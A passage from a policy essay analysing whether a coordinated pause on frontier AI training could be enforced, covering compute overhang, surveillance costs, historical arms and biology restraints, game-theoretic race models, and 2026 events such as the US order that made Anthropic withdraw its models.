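Deleting the model would not solve this, because a developer could delete every copy and still have no way to prove it to a rival. The most capable models that anyone can download take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap hard drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. If the model can do AI research, a secret copy could also help someone invent more efficient training methods, which would weaken the training limit too.

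Barnett concludes that governments should stop before anyone trains such a model, because nobody will be able to recognize the point of no return in advance. This is a good argument against waiting to prepare, but a weaker one for pausing at any particular date, because it would apply equally at every level of AI and he does not estimate how close the danger is. He also says much less about changes that could make restraint easier, such as better monitoring hardware or an accident that frightens governments into cooperating.

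Finished models are hard to control, which is as much a problem for safe scaling as for a pause. If a company finds a dangerous flaw after training, its plan is to withhold the model, which works only if nobody steals it. If a Chinese or American company publishes a model for anyone to download, no later safety rule can recall it. Someone who argues that a late pause would fail because models are easy to copy should also explain how developers will keep them safe without a pause.

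Barnett's recommendations are modest. Governments would track chips, build location checks into new ones, encourage small customers to rent compute instead of buying it, and require companies to report dangerous capabilities. These measures would be nearly as useful to a government that wanted safe scaling as to one that wanted a pause.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

The US government has already forced an AI company to withdraw its best models. On Friday 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the US or working for the company. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic shut both models off for everyone to make sure it complied.

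In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the company as saying the order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time. Willison was sending the model a test message every minute, and his access ended at 9:59pm, less than five hours later.

Two weeks after the ban, the government let some "trusted" American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and it then dropped the controls entirely (Outlook Business, *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, 2026). Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide by 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

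The episode shows that governments can sometimes act fast enough to control AI companies. It should also encourage supporters of safe scaling, which requires that someone be able to withdraw a faulty model. But this was an easy case, because one law-abiding American company ran the models on computers it controlled. The government did not have to find hidden chips, stop training or persuade another country. If thousands of people had already downloaded the models, nobody could have withdrawn them.

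Critics of a pause can also cite this order. It gave no details of the security concern and was so broad that every customer lost access, and the government reversed its decision within three weeks. A pause run the same way would be fast and strict at first, but nobody could be sure how long it would last.

### What happened to earlier restraints

Supporters and opponents of a pause both have historical examples, and they tend to choose the ones that suit them. The outcomes are mixed.

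Two pauses in biology have been fairly successful. In 1974 leading scientists asked colleagues to hold off on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers seem to have complied, and the next year participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety guidelines. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous. It lifted the halt in December 2017, after writing a procedure for reviewing such work.

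Both pauses ended roughly as their supporters intended, which counts against the claim that temporary bans always become permanent. But scientists only had to give up some experiments for a while, and no country expected to gain a decisive lead by continuing. The 2014 pause also applied only to federal funding, so private and foreign laboratories could continue.

Bitter rivals have signed nuclear agreements. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect, and the US and the Soviet Union kept testing underground for more than 25 years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 has been more successful, with 191 members, though India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it and North Korea left to build its own. The 1991 START treaty led to hundreds of inspections within a few years, so governments that deeply distrust each other will sometimes let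 inspectors in.

How good this record looks depends on how much harm one exception could do. The world has survived four extra nuclear powers, but MIRI's researchers think a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, in which case even one exception would be too many.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the most worrying example. It had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while running a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected for years that the programme existed, but it continued. Even if a large secret AI project would be noticed, as supporters of a training limit often say, it might not be stopped.

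Export controls have a mixed history as well. During the Cold War, Western countries jointly restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. Soviet computing stayed well behind the West's, though central planning was partly to blame. Some companies also evaded the controls. In the 1980s, a subsidiary of Toshiba and a Norwegian company illegally sold the Soviet navy equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

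Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group, has studied technologies that people held back from despite strong incentives to use them. His cases include nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and trials that infect volunteers to test vaccines. Most of the restraint came from regulation, public opposition and professional ethics, with little need for worldwide inspections. This suggests that public opinion could help enforce a pause. But such restraint is often local. China built dozens of nuclear reactors while construction in the US almost stopped, and a pause on AI would be much less useful if it held in only some countries.

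### How long enforcement could last

A simple calculation shows how much depends on controlling research. Suppose that training a dangerous model now takes 1,000 times as much compute as the MIRI limit allows. The real figure is unknown. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a dangerous model fits under the limit after

t = ln(1,000) / ln(r) years.

- At 60 times a year, this takes 1.7 years.
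- At 10 times a year, it takes 3 years.
- At 3 times a year, it takes 6.3 years.
- If research controls cut progress to 1.5 times a year, it takes 17 years.

Governments could respond by lowering the limit, but it is already about what 16 H100s, the largest unmonitored cluster, can reach in two years. To enforce a much lower limit, inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller machines, and eventually ordinary home computers. Secret projects could also shorten these times, and so could a drop in the time officials have to act after finding one.

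A training limit without research controls therefore seems feasible for a few years at most, and perhaps less than two if the fastest estimates are right. Peter Barnett is more pessimistic and thinks governments couldn't restrain AI for more than a few months without some research limits. With effective research limits, a decade or more looks technically possible, but politics might end the agreement sooner, which Plan A also treats as a serious risk.

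### What it would cost in surveillance

For the first few years, governments would mainly watch chip factories, data centres and companies that buy a lot of hardware. That would be expensive and would expose some trade secrets, but few people would notice it in their daily lives. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities in a similar way.

Limits on research would be much more intrusive. MIRI's draft would stop people from publishing, teaching or funding banned research, and officials would monitor the careers of people who used to do it. MIRI estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. American law treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional. Applying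 similar rules to a field this large and open would be a much bigger step. MIRI calls research restrictions "normally a bad idea" and says monitoring home computers would be morally undesirable.

Like Kokotajlo, they argue that continued scaling carries a greater risk of authoritarianism. This is a serious possibility, and it would be unfair to count the surveillance under a pause while ignoring it. But their comparison should assume safeguards for both options or for neither. Instead, they say that safeguards could probably prevent governments from misusing the treaty, while assuming that a private company would build superintelligence with minimal public oversight.

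Safe scaling would need some surveillance too. Companies have to vet and monitor their employees to keep spies out, and someone has to monitor customers' requests to enforce rules against dangerous uses. Cheap and dangerous models could also lead governments to adopt the kind of surveillance that Matthew Barnett feared from a pause. A pause would start with more surveillance but could end up with less if it prevented dangerous models from spreading.

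## Whether a pause builds up a dangerous compute overhang

Inspectors who can find every AI chip can stop people from training new models on them. But unless governments also limit chip production, chips will keep accumulating, and whoever resumes training will have far more of them than when the pause began. These unused chips are the compute overhang that opponents of a pause warn about.

*Cruxes for overhang* (Zach Stein-Perlman, AI Impacts, 2023) defines overhang more broadly, as the extent to which leading labs could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and the rules let them. This includes software or algorithmic overhang, the better methods that researchers work out during a pause but cannot yet use in a big training run. It also includes compute for running models. One reader of the essay pointed out that OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips but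 could run it on about eight. A company that had just trained a model able to do AI research could therefore run a huge number of copies at once.

### Three claims under one name

People who object to a pause because of overhang often don't say how much they think overhang matters. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a post drafted in August 2023, separates the claim that overhang makes a pause less helpful from the claim that it makes a pause harmful. A third claim falls between these two.

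- **A pause gains less time than its length.** This follows if labs progress faster after the pause than they would have at the same stage without it. A 24-month pause that delays dangerous AI by 10 months has still delayed it.
- **Progress after a pause is faster and so more dangerous.** This also requires the limit to end suddenly, or somebody to get around it. And it requires speed itself to be dangerous, for example because people miss warning signs when they are in a hurry.
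- **A pause is worse than no pause.** For this, the harm from faster progress has to outweigh everything people gain by waiting, including the chance that dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived during the pause.

Evidence that labs would catch up quickly supports the claim about time, but more is needed to show that a pause would do harm.

### Two models of what happens when training resumes

Stein-Perlman describes two simple models. In one, an underlying curve sets what labs could achieve at each date, and labs return to that curve as soon as the pause ends. In the other, progress picks up where it stopped and continues at its old rate, so a 24-month pause delays everything by 24 months. Stein-Perlman expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two but doesn't know where.

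- **How much compute achieves by itself.** Suppose someone had trained a model with GPT-4's compute in 2018. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, compute is what matters and labs with more chips can catch up. If it would have been much worse, they also need years of better methods.
- **Whether labs can skip steps.** A training run of 10²⁸ operations will probably go better if the lab did one of 10²⁷ the year before.
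- **Whether AI progress feeds itself.** New models bring in revenue, investors, recruits and data from users, and they help with research. A pause interrupts all of this, which makes a full catch-up less likely.
- **How the limit ends.** It could expire on a set date, a court could strike it down, or a government could drop it after a scare about a rival. If the government raises the limit gradually instead, labs cannot use all the extra compute at once.

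### A 24-month pause in numbers

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) assumes that installed compute doubles every six months and that the pace of research grows with the square root of compute. Under these assumptions, a 24-month pause ends with 16 times as much compute as it began with, and research restarts 4 times as fast.

Since the pace doubles every 12 months, the total research done by month t without a pause is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1. The pause forgoes 2^(24/12) − 1 = 3 units of research, which labs have to make up before they reach any later milestone. A capability that would have arrived at month T therefore arrives at month T′, where

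2^(T′/12) = 2^(T/12) + 3.

The 24-month pause would delay a capability due at month 24 by about 9.7 months, to month 33.7. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), derives the same relation for a pause of any length. The relation also holds when better models speed up research, provided the speed-up depends only on how capable the models are.

The result depends a good deal on what happens during the pause. In the table, slower chip growth means compute doubles every 12 months during the pause and every 6 months afterwards. Continued work on methods means that research continues at half its usual pace and that labs can use the results as soon as training resumes.

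| During the 24-month pause | Restart pace | Due at month 12 | Due at month 24 | Due at month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips grow as usual, research stops | 4× | 27.9 | 33.7 | 41.5 |
| Chips grow more slowly, research stops | 2× | 31.0 | 39.9 | 50.0 |
| Chips stop growing, research stops | 1× | 36.0 | 48.0 | 60.0 |
| Chips grow as usual, work on methods continues | 4× | 24.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 |
| Chips grow more slowly, work on methods continues | 2× | 24.0 | 36.0 | 48.0 |

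If the stock of chips grows as usual, the delay shrinks for more distant milestones, and a capability due at month 60 arrives less than two months late. This is close to the model in which labs return to the old curve. If the stock stops growing, every capability arrives 24 months late, as in the model where progress resumes at its old rate. Much of the disagreement between the two models therefore depends on how the stock of chips grows. If it grows more slowly than usual and research stops, the delay is always more than a year, because the world never makes up the missing chips.

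The jump after a pause is most sudden if work on methods continues during it. If chip growth also stays normal, then once the pause ended labs could build a model that would otherwise have arrived around month 16. In practice training would take some months, but there would be no intermediate models to learn from. Supporters who want to pause training but not research should expect less delay and a bigger jump than if research paused too.

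### Whether faster progress is more dangerous

In the basic example, labs pass through each level of capability faster than they would have without a pause. They go 4 times as fast at first, 2.5 times as fast at the level due at month 12 and 1.75 times as fast at the level due at month 24. The speedup is greatest just after training resumes, which weakens the case for a surgical pause, since that pause is supposed to come just before AI becomes dangerous.

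Faster development also has an advantage, since labs spend less time at each dangerous level of capability. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* separates the danger of using a model of a given capability, which adds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which adds up with each gain in capability. The paper borrows a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which full-speed development takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that beats human experts at everything, and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

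In that scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything from it. Labs wait while their models are fairly safe, then pass more quickly through the more dangerous levels. A pause from which nobody learns anything raises the risk if it starts after about month 12.8, because by then the models are dangerous to keep running.

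This result assumes that the danger of training stronger models rises only in proportion to speed. If going twice as fast is more than twice as dangerous, catching up after a pause could make a catastrophe more likely. It seems plausible that danger rises faster than speed, because evaluators and governments need some minimum time to react. But critics who cite overhang have to argue for this, not just show that progress would be faster after a pause.

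A pause also changes how much time researchers have with each generation of models. In the basic example, labs cover 24 months of progress in 9.7 months after the pause, so researchers gain 24 months with today's models and lose 14.3 months with the successively stronger ones that follow. If time is all that counts, the pause is worth it when a month with today's models is worth at least 60% of a month with the later ones. With slower chip growth, this threshold falls to about a third.

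Stein-Perlman thinks time is more valuable when very dangerous models are close, because researchers have better models to study and people understand the situation better. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* accepts this for the sake of argument, but replies that many people who make this point also expect the last stages before such models to go quickly without a pause. If those stages would take only a year or two, there isn't much of that valuable time to lose, and much of it would be lost only if labs used up the overhang within months.

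### The search for overhangs in other technologies

In 2023, in work for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies. He went through several hundred graphs of progress from 21 case studies and a database with 135 entries. An overhang would appear as steady growth, then a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a ban, then rapid growth back to the old trend because something the technology depended on had improved during the pause.

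The closest match to an overhang he found was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War. The record rose in 1947, but big improvements came only in 1963, when drivers began using jet engines developed for aircraft. It then rose very fast for two years but never quite returned to the old trend, and another pause followed.

Optical cables looked even more like an overhang on the graph, but the pause came from the technology itself. The next generation of cables was not useful until engineers got three changes to work together. Heninger also considered Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, but could not find good data on production costs.

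He suggested three reasons why overhangs might be rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. A ban also drives away investors and talented people, who may not come back. And if an industry is a big customer for some input, such as chips, halting the industry slows progress in that input. People who want to deregulate nuclear power, for instance, hope that the cost of building reactors will return to what it was in the 1960s, but they do not expect it to fall to where the 1960s trend would have taken it by now.

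Readers offered the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s as a counterexample. The treaties limited warships while aircraft kept improving, and the US then built a huge fleet of aircraft carriers during World War II. Heninger found the data on fleet sizes unreliable, and he thought navies grow mainly because governments are worried about war. Even if he is right, an AI agreement might also collapse when its members start to fear one another, and they would then spend heavily to catch up.

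The search is decent evidence against treating a full catch-up as the normal result of a pause, but much weaker evidence that AI would not catch up. Most of the graphs contained no pause with an outside cause, so an overhang had few chances to appear. Another reader objected that most technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper. Heninger concluded that an overhang was plausible and worth worrying about, but not the most likely outcome.

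His first explanation also supports an argument against a pause. If governments seldom lift bans completely, a sudden jump is less likely, but the permanent ban that Matthew Barnett fears is more likely. Opponents of a pause can worry about both, but the more likely they think a permanent ban is, the less weight they should give to overhang.

### Whether the chips would keep coming

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that a pause would reduce investment in chip design, chip factories, data centres and research, because AI companies pay for so much of it. Critics answer that most of the demand would remain if training stopped, since customers would still be using the existing models. A podcast write-up by Tom Reed describes a "product overhang", meaning that society could spend years learning to make better use of current models even if nobody trained new ones. That would lower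 the economic cost of a pause, but it also suggests that companies would keep buying chips.

How much compute builds up during a pause also depends on construction times. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives two examples of data centres that need more than a gigawatt of power. Meta expects to finish one in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after starting, while the developer Crusoe planned to build one in Texas in about two years. Significantly upgrading a chip factory also takes about two years. During a pause of a year or two, many of the new chips would therefore go to sites already under construction, unless companies cancelled their orders. In a pause of five or ten years, supply would depend much more on demand. If construction fell behind, companies would need years to catch up after the pause.

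Continued scaling would run into the same limits. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt expect a shortage of skilled people to limit how many chips the world can make by 2034, though they still think production could expand a lot. If compute doubled only once a year, with or without a pause, a 24-month pause would end with 4 times the compute it started with, instead of 16 times. A capability due at month 24 would then arrive at month 38, a delay of 14 months instead of 9.7.

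For a short pause, it seems reasonable to assume nearly normal chip growth, which would create a real but limited overhang. A long pause could build up far more compute, but forecasts of how much are far less certain. Governments can limit the overhang by capping chip production, as MIRI's draft treaty would allow.

### How overhang can weaken a pause that is still in force

Stein-Perlman points out that what labs could do without a limit doesn't matter if nobody can evade the limit and governments never lift it. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, from November 2026, suggests that growing compute can itself make a limit harder to keep, because unused chips would make a breakout (a party's return to forbidden development) faster and so more tempting.

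The model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower progresses through its own research and by learning from the leader. If the leader alone stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it and takes 12 months to catch up. If both stop, the gap between their models stays the same, but both keep accumulating chips. A secret project by the follower could then catch up in 12 months if it began at the start of the pause, in 8.6 months if it began a year later, and in 5.7 months if it began after two years. A later start therefore shortens the leader's response window, the time it has to act before the project gives its rival a decisive lead.

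Gan then asks whether both countries would choose to keep the agreement. In the main example, each country values a successful joint pause at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and a successful breakout at 3.2. If inspectors catch one country cheating in time, the other restarts and both return to the open race.

1. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if inspectors catch it in time. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught reaches (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.
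2. Inspectors have to reach that 32% within the response window, so a shorter window requires more intensive monitoring. The monitoring needed is inversely proportional to the length of the window.
3. Each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, so it will not spend more than 1.5 on monitoring.
4. At the costs Gan assumes, monitoring uses up the whole 1.5 when the window falls to 6.89 months. This happens 18.9 months into the pause.

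After that, cheating could still be deterred, but at a price neither country would pay. Changing the inputs moves the date considerably.

| Version of the example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
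| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the joint pause safer, so both countries have more to lose by ending it. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation does not break down at month 31.8. Gan assumes a 36-month pause, so from month 31.8 a secret project could no longer catch up before the planned restart, and the model no longer applies.

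The calibration is illustrative, and Gan warns against reading the dates as estimates of how long a treaty would last. The values that the countries place on survival and control are not based on evidence. The main example also fixes the response window for the leader's own breakout at 12 months. If that window shrinks in the same way, cooperation can end at month 12.4.

The biggest assumption may be that a follower wins something decisive by overtaking the paused leader. In the same calibration, a follower that cheated throughout the 36 months would get ahead, but the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the most advanced level first, so the breakout would not be decisive if only the final lead matters. The results also depend on how dangerous governments think a race is. If the main example used the 75% scenario's own, higher risks, the leader would at first rather wait than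 restart the race. Its threat to respond would become credible only after 6.1 months, and cooperation would last until month 10.4.

The mechanism seems likely to hold even with better estimates. If chips accumulate, inspectors who could give enough warning in the first year may not be able to in the third. The parties to an agreement could tighten inspections over time, end the pause earlier, or limit chip production. If compute stopped growing altogether, the window in Gan's model would stop shrinking, though better methods could still shorten it in practice.

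This matters for Plan A, whose second pause lasts about five years, and for anyone who thinks a pause lasting until AI is safe has no overhang problem.

### Sudden jumps with and without a pause

Critics of a pause warn about sudden jumps but seldom ask whether continued scaling would bring them too. Recursive self-improvement could speed up progress sharply without any pause. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) read the AI employees' letter of July 2026 as claiming that frontier companies are close to fully automating AI research.

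In Gan's scenario, the climb in capability takes 18 months at full speed with no pause, and the second half takes only about 3 of them. If a 24-month pause came first and growth in chips continued as usual, the whole climb would take about 6.5 months and the second half about 1.4. The pause makes the jump worse, but the jump is alarming either way. A critic who thinks 1.4 months is too short for anyone to react should also explain how people would use 3 months.

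Some opponents also argue that a pause would be followed by a burst of progress and would permanently end America's lead over China. These claims are in tension. If American labs could catch up almost at once to where they would have been without a pause, they would lose little of their lead once it was over, and if they could not, the overhang is smaller than the critics suggest. A separate objection is that China might do something decisive during the pause.

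Supporters of a pause sometimes make the opposite mistake. One answered the overhang objection by saying that a pause followed by explosive progress would be a "failed" pause, and that a real one would also stop work on chips and methods and last until everyone agreed that AI was safe. This reply describes an idealized pause. A government deciding whether to begin one needs to know what happens if the next government ends it early, and even Plan A says its agreement might well not last.

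Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from July 2026, estimates how fast AI could advance if the Plan A deal collapsed. Plan A holds back software while compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that 10 times as much compute makes an explosion of AI progress about 5 times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, that explosion would be 25 times as fast, and a year's progress could take two weeks. In 2040 it would be about 600 times as fast, and a year's progress could take less than a day.

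These figures depend heavily on how much faster research goes with extra compute. Under the square-root rule, the same growth would make progress 10 times as fast in 2033 and 100 times as fast in 2040. A year's progress would take about five weeks in 2033 and less than four days in 2040, which would still leave almost no time to react. Researchers could use the extra compute to make AI safer, but it also makes a failed agreement far more dangerous.

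The AI Futures Project accepts that an international agreement could end this way, which is why Plan A keeps new data centres open to attack. It thinks overhang matters less for a slowdown in the US alone, which could last only about a year before China caught up. It also notes that a domestic halt to training has a less visible problem, because companies that had to use all their compute to serve customers could generate and save training data beforehand while their researchers kept making models cheaper to run.

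In another online discussion, a supporter of pausing complained that critics usually aim the overhang argument at a "straw-Pause", a demand to stop until safety catches up, with no details. The argument sounds decisive against such a demand because nobody can calculate how big the overhang would be. The complaint is fair, though the same supporter admitted that advocates without a concrete proposal prefer not to look at the problem. Both sides could estimate the overhang if a proposal specified how long the pause would last, whether chip production and research would continue, and how the limit would end.

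Stein-Perlman recommends a limit that rises gradually, or one that is later replaced by safety tests on each training run, over a limit that expires all at once. In the 24-month example, a government that wanted research to restart at its old pace could at first limit labs to a sixteenth of their enlarged compute for the work that had previously used all of their research compute. The labs would have a strong reason to lobby for the rest, so a gradual exit would need nearly as much political support as the pause itself.

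## Whether rivals race, and what slows them

A compute overhang is most dangerous if a rival breaks the pause, or if a government ends it early for fear that a rival will, so both sides need a view of how rivals behave. In April 2023, a month after the open letter, technology experts told a Senate subcommittee that an American pause would only give China more power to develop AI that favours its own political system, Fox News reported. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project cited the race as a reason to slow down. Axios' *First look* (2026) quoted its call for "an international deal between all major world powers to avoid a dangerous race".

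Opponents of a pause argue that rivals would race through it, so stopping is pointless. Supporters argue that the race itself makes AI dangerous, so governments have to stop it. Each argument depends on a forecast of how rivals behave, and whoever makes the argument has to use the same forecast to judge both pausing and scaling. A treaty can change how much a rival gains by racing, or how much outsiders can see of its work, but it can't make a reckless government careful.

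### When slowing down pays

Suppose two labs share a market worth 10. At equal speeds each gets 5, but if one races while the other slows, the racer gets 8 and the other gets 2. A catastrophe would leave both with nothing, so each lab's expected payoff is its share multiplied by the chance of avoiding one. If both slow, there is no danger. The table gives one lab's expected payoff at three invented levels of danger.

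| | Mild danger | Serious danger | Extreme danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe if one lab races | 10% | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of catastrophe if both race | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| Payoff if both slow | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Payoff from racing while the rival slows | 7.2 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Payoff from slowing while the rival races | 1.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Payoff if both race | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| **Stable outcomes** | Both race | Both slow, or both race | Both slow |

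If the danger from AI is mild, rival labs face a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever its rival does, each lab does better by racing, although both would be better off if they slowed together. If the danger is serious, they face a coordination game. Each lab does best by doing what its rival does, so both racing and both slowing are stable outcomes. If the danger is extreme, each lab does best by slowing, whatever its rival does.

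The two games also call for different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab will keep a promise to slow only if the penalty for breaking it is greater than the 2.2 the lab would gain by racing. In the coordination game, a lab will slow without any penalty if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to slow too.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the race a prisoner's dilemma because a lab that slows alone risks defeat. But such a lab falls behind in all three columns, so this risk doesn't distinguish the games. They differ in whether a lab would still race if it knew that its rivals had slowed.

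At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He said "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take these answers to mean that each firm would slow down if its rivals did, which would make the race a coordination game. But a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would have a reason to say the same thing, because it also gains when its rivals slow down.

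Each lab acts on its own estimate of the danger, and rivals' estimates may differ. If one lab thinks the danger is mild, it will race whatever the others do, and a lab that thinks the danger is serious then does better by racing too. Only a lab that thinks the danger is extreme would stop alone, as Häggström wants Anthropic to do. An author who expects a rival to slow down because AI is dangerous therefore has to show that the rival believes it is dangerous.

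*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds the same three zones in a fuller model. Two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and the risk of disaster grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of that knowledge. Faster safety progress makes it easier to sustain a slow pace, but the race can continue even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Slowing down is harder when capabilities are hidden, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

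In the slow outcome of this model, the trailing firm races until it catches up, while the leader stops at some point and waits. So a rival's racing to catch up does not show that it would keep racing afterward.

### What makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman made one of the earliest formal models of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

1. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
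2. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. A large μ means that skill counts for more than cutting corners.
3. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
4. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The enmity e runs from 0, for a team that does not care who wins, to 1, for a team that finds losing as bad as a disaster.

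If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, where μ measures how much capability matters to winning. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where s is the team's level of safety and e is the enmity between teams. With n teams, the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(e × n), so teams choose less safety when there are more of them, when enmity is greater, or when capability matters less.

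With μ = 2 and e = 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity lowers the two-team figures to 0%, 19% and 23%. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. The one exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Adding teams can then make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more of them competing. The race is also usually more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities, but if skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer when all capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own.

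This result seems to contradict the usual advice to make AI companies more transparent, but transparency about who has stopped can help even if transparency about who is ahead does harm. Teams in this model choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to each other afterwards, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms can see each other stop and then stop too. If they take long enough to learn that a rival has stopped, there are outcomes in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

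In that model, if each firm thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops, low trust always leads to disaster. With moderate trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm would rather wait to see its rival stop than stop first.

Both sides can use *Racing to the Precipice*. It supports pause campaigners' claim that competition makes developers less careful. It also supports the argument for keeping a big lead, because when capabilities are public, the leading team takes more precautions the further ahead it is, though it has to give up some of its lead to do so. The model doesn't include an option to pause, so it can't show whether a pause would hold.

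### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Li Gan, November 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up AI development. In its model, three labs each decide how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. Finishing early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. The model again uses the AI Futures Project's scenario, with 18 months of full-speed development and a 75% chance of catastrophe.

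If a common rule set the same research share for every lab, chosen to maximize their joint profits, development would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%. To explain the gap, Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the total danger (the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period) before a lab will accept it.

| Reason to hurry | Reduction needed for one month's delay |
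|---|---|
| Profits are worth more if they come sooner | 0.25 points |
| The lab ignores the danger its speed adds for the other two | 0.50 points |
| A head start improves the odds of winning the prize | 7.5 points |
| **Racing lab, total** | **about 8.3 points** |

Under the common rule, only the first reason remains, because some lab gets the prize anyway and the rule includes the danger to everyone. The labs therefore accept far more delay.

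The 18 months are an assumption. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on research, then sets the prize's importance high enough that they would choose to do so. At that setting, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The prize's share of the gap in catastrophe risk depends on the order in which the causes are removed. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap, but removing it second closes only 39%. The average is 65%, which falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

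The comparison of 75% with 6% is also between a realistic race and an idealized rule. Under the common rule, labs spend 0.06% of their compute on capability research, which is close to a pause. All of them obey for almost six years, even though any lab could improve its odds by cheating. Gan also reports less idealized versions, which are more useful for choosing a policy.

- If the rule could delay AI by at most 12 months, development would take 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.
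- If one lab adopted the 0.06% share by itself, its rivals would cut their research only from 50% of compute to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would be 57%.
- If every lab raised its safety research from 5% of compute to 25% but kept racing, they would also raise capability research to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 54%.

The number of labs matters too, as it did for Armstrong and colleagues. Two labs would take about 28 months with a 53% chance of catastrophe, and four or five would take under 15 months with an 81% chance. Publishing every capability finding immediately would also slow labs to the pace of the common rule, because no lab could get ahead. This gives some support to the transparency in Plan A, although real publications come late, omit details, and also reach foreign rivals, which the model does not include.

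### What companies did in 2026

All the models imply that a lab gains little by slowing alone when the danger is moderate, and the events of 2026 are a useful check on that result. Company leaders did talk about slowing down. On 4 June, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. In late July, Altman said that he had discussed the need for a slower pace with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the employees' letter. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. Amodei's essay came out the next day.

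The AI Daily Brief recorded the criticism that the employees' letter showed the industry asking Washington to stop work the industry could stop itself. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the obvious answer that each company can slow its own work but none can slow the others.

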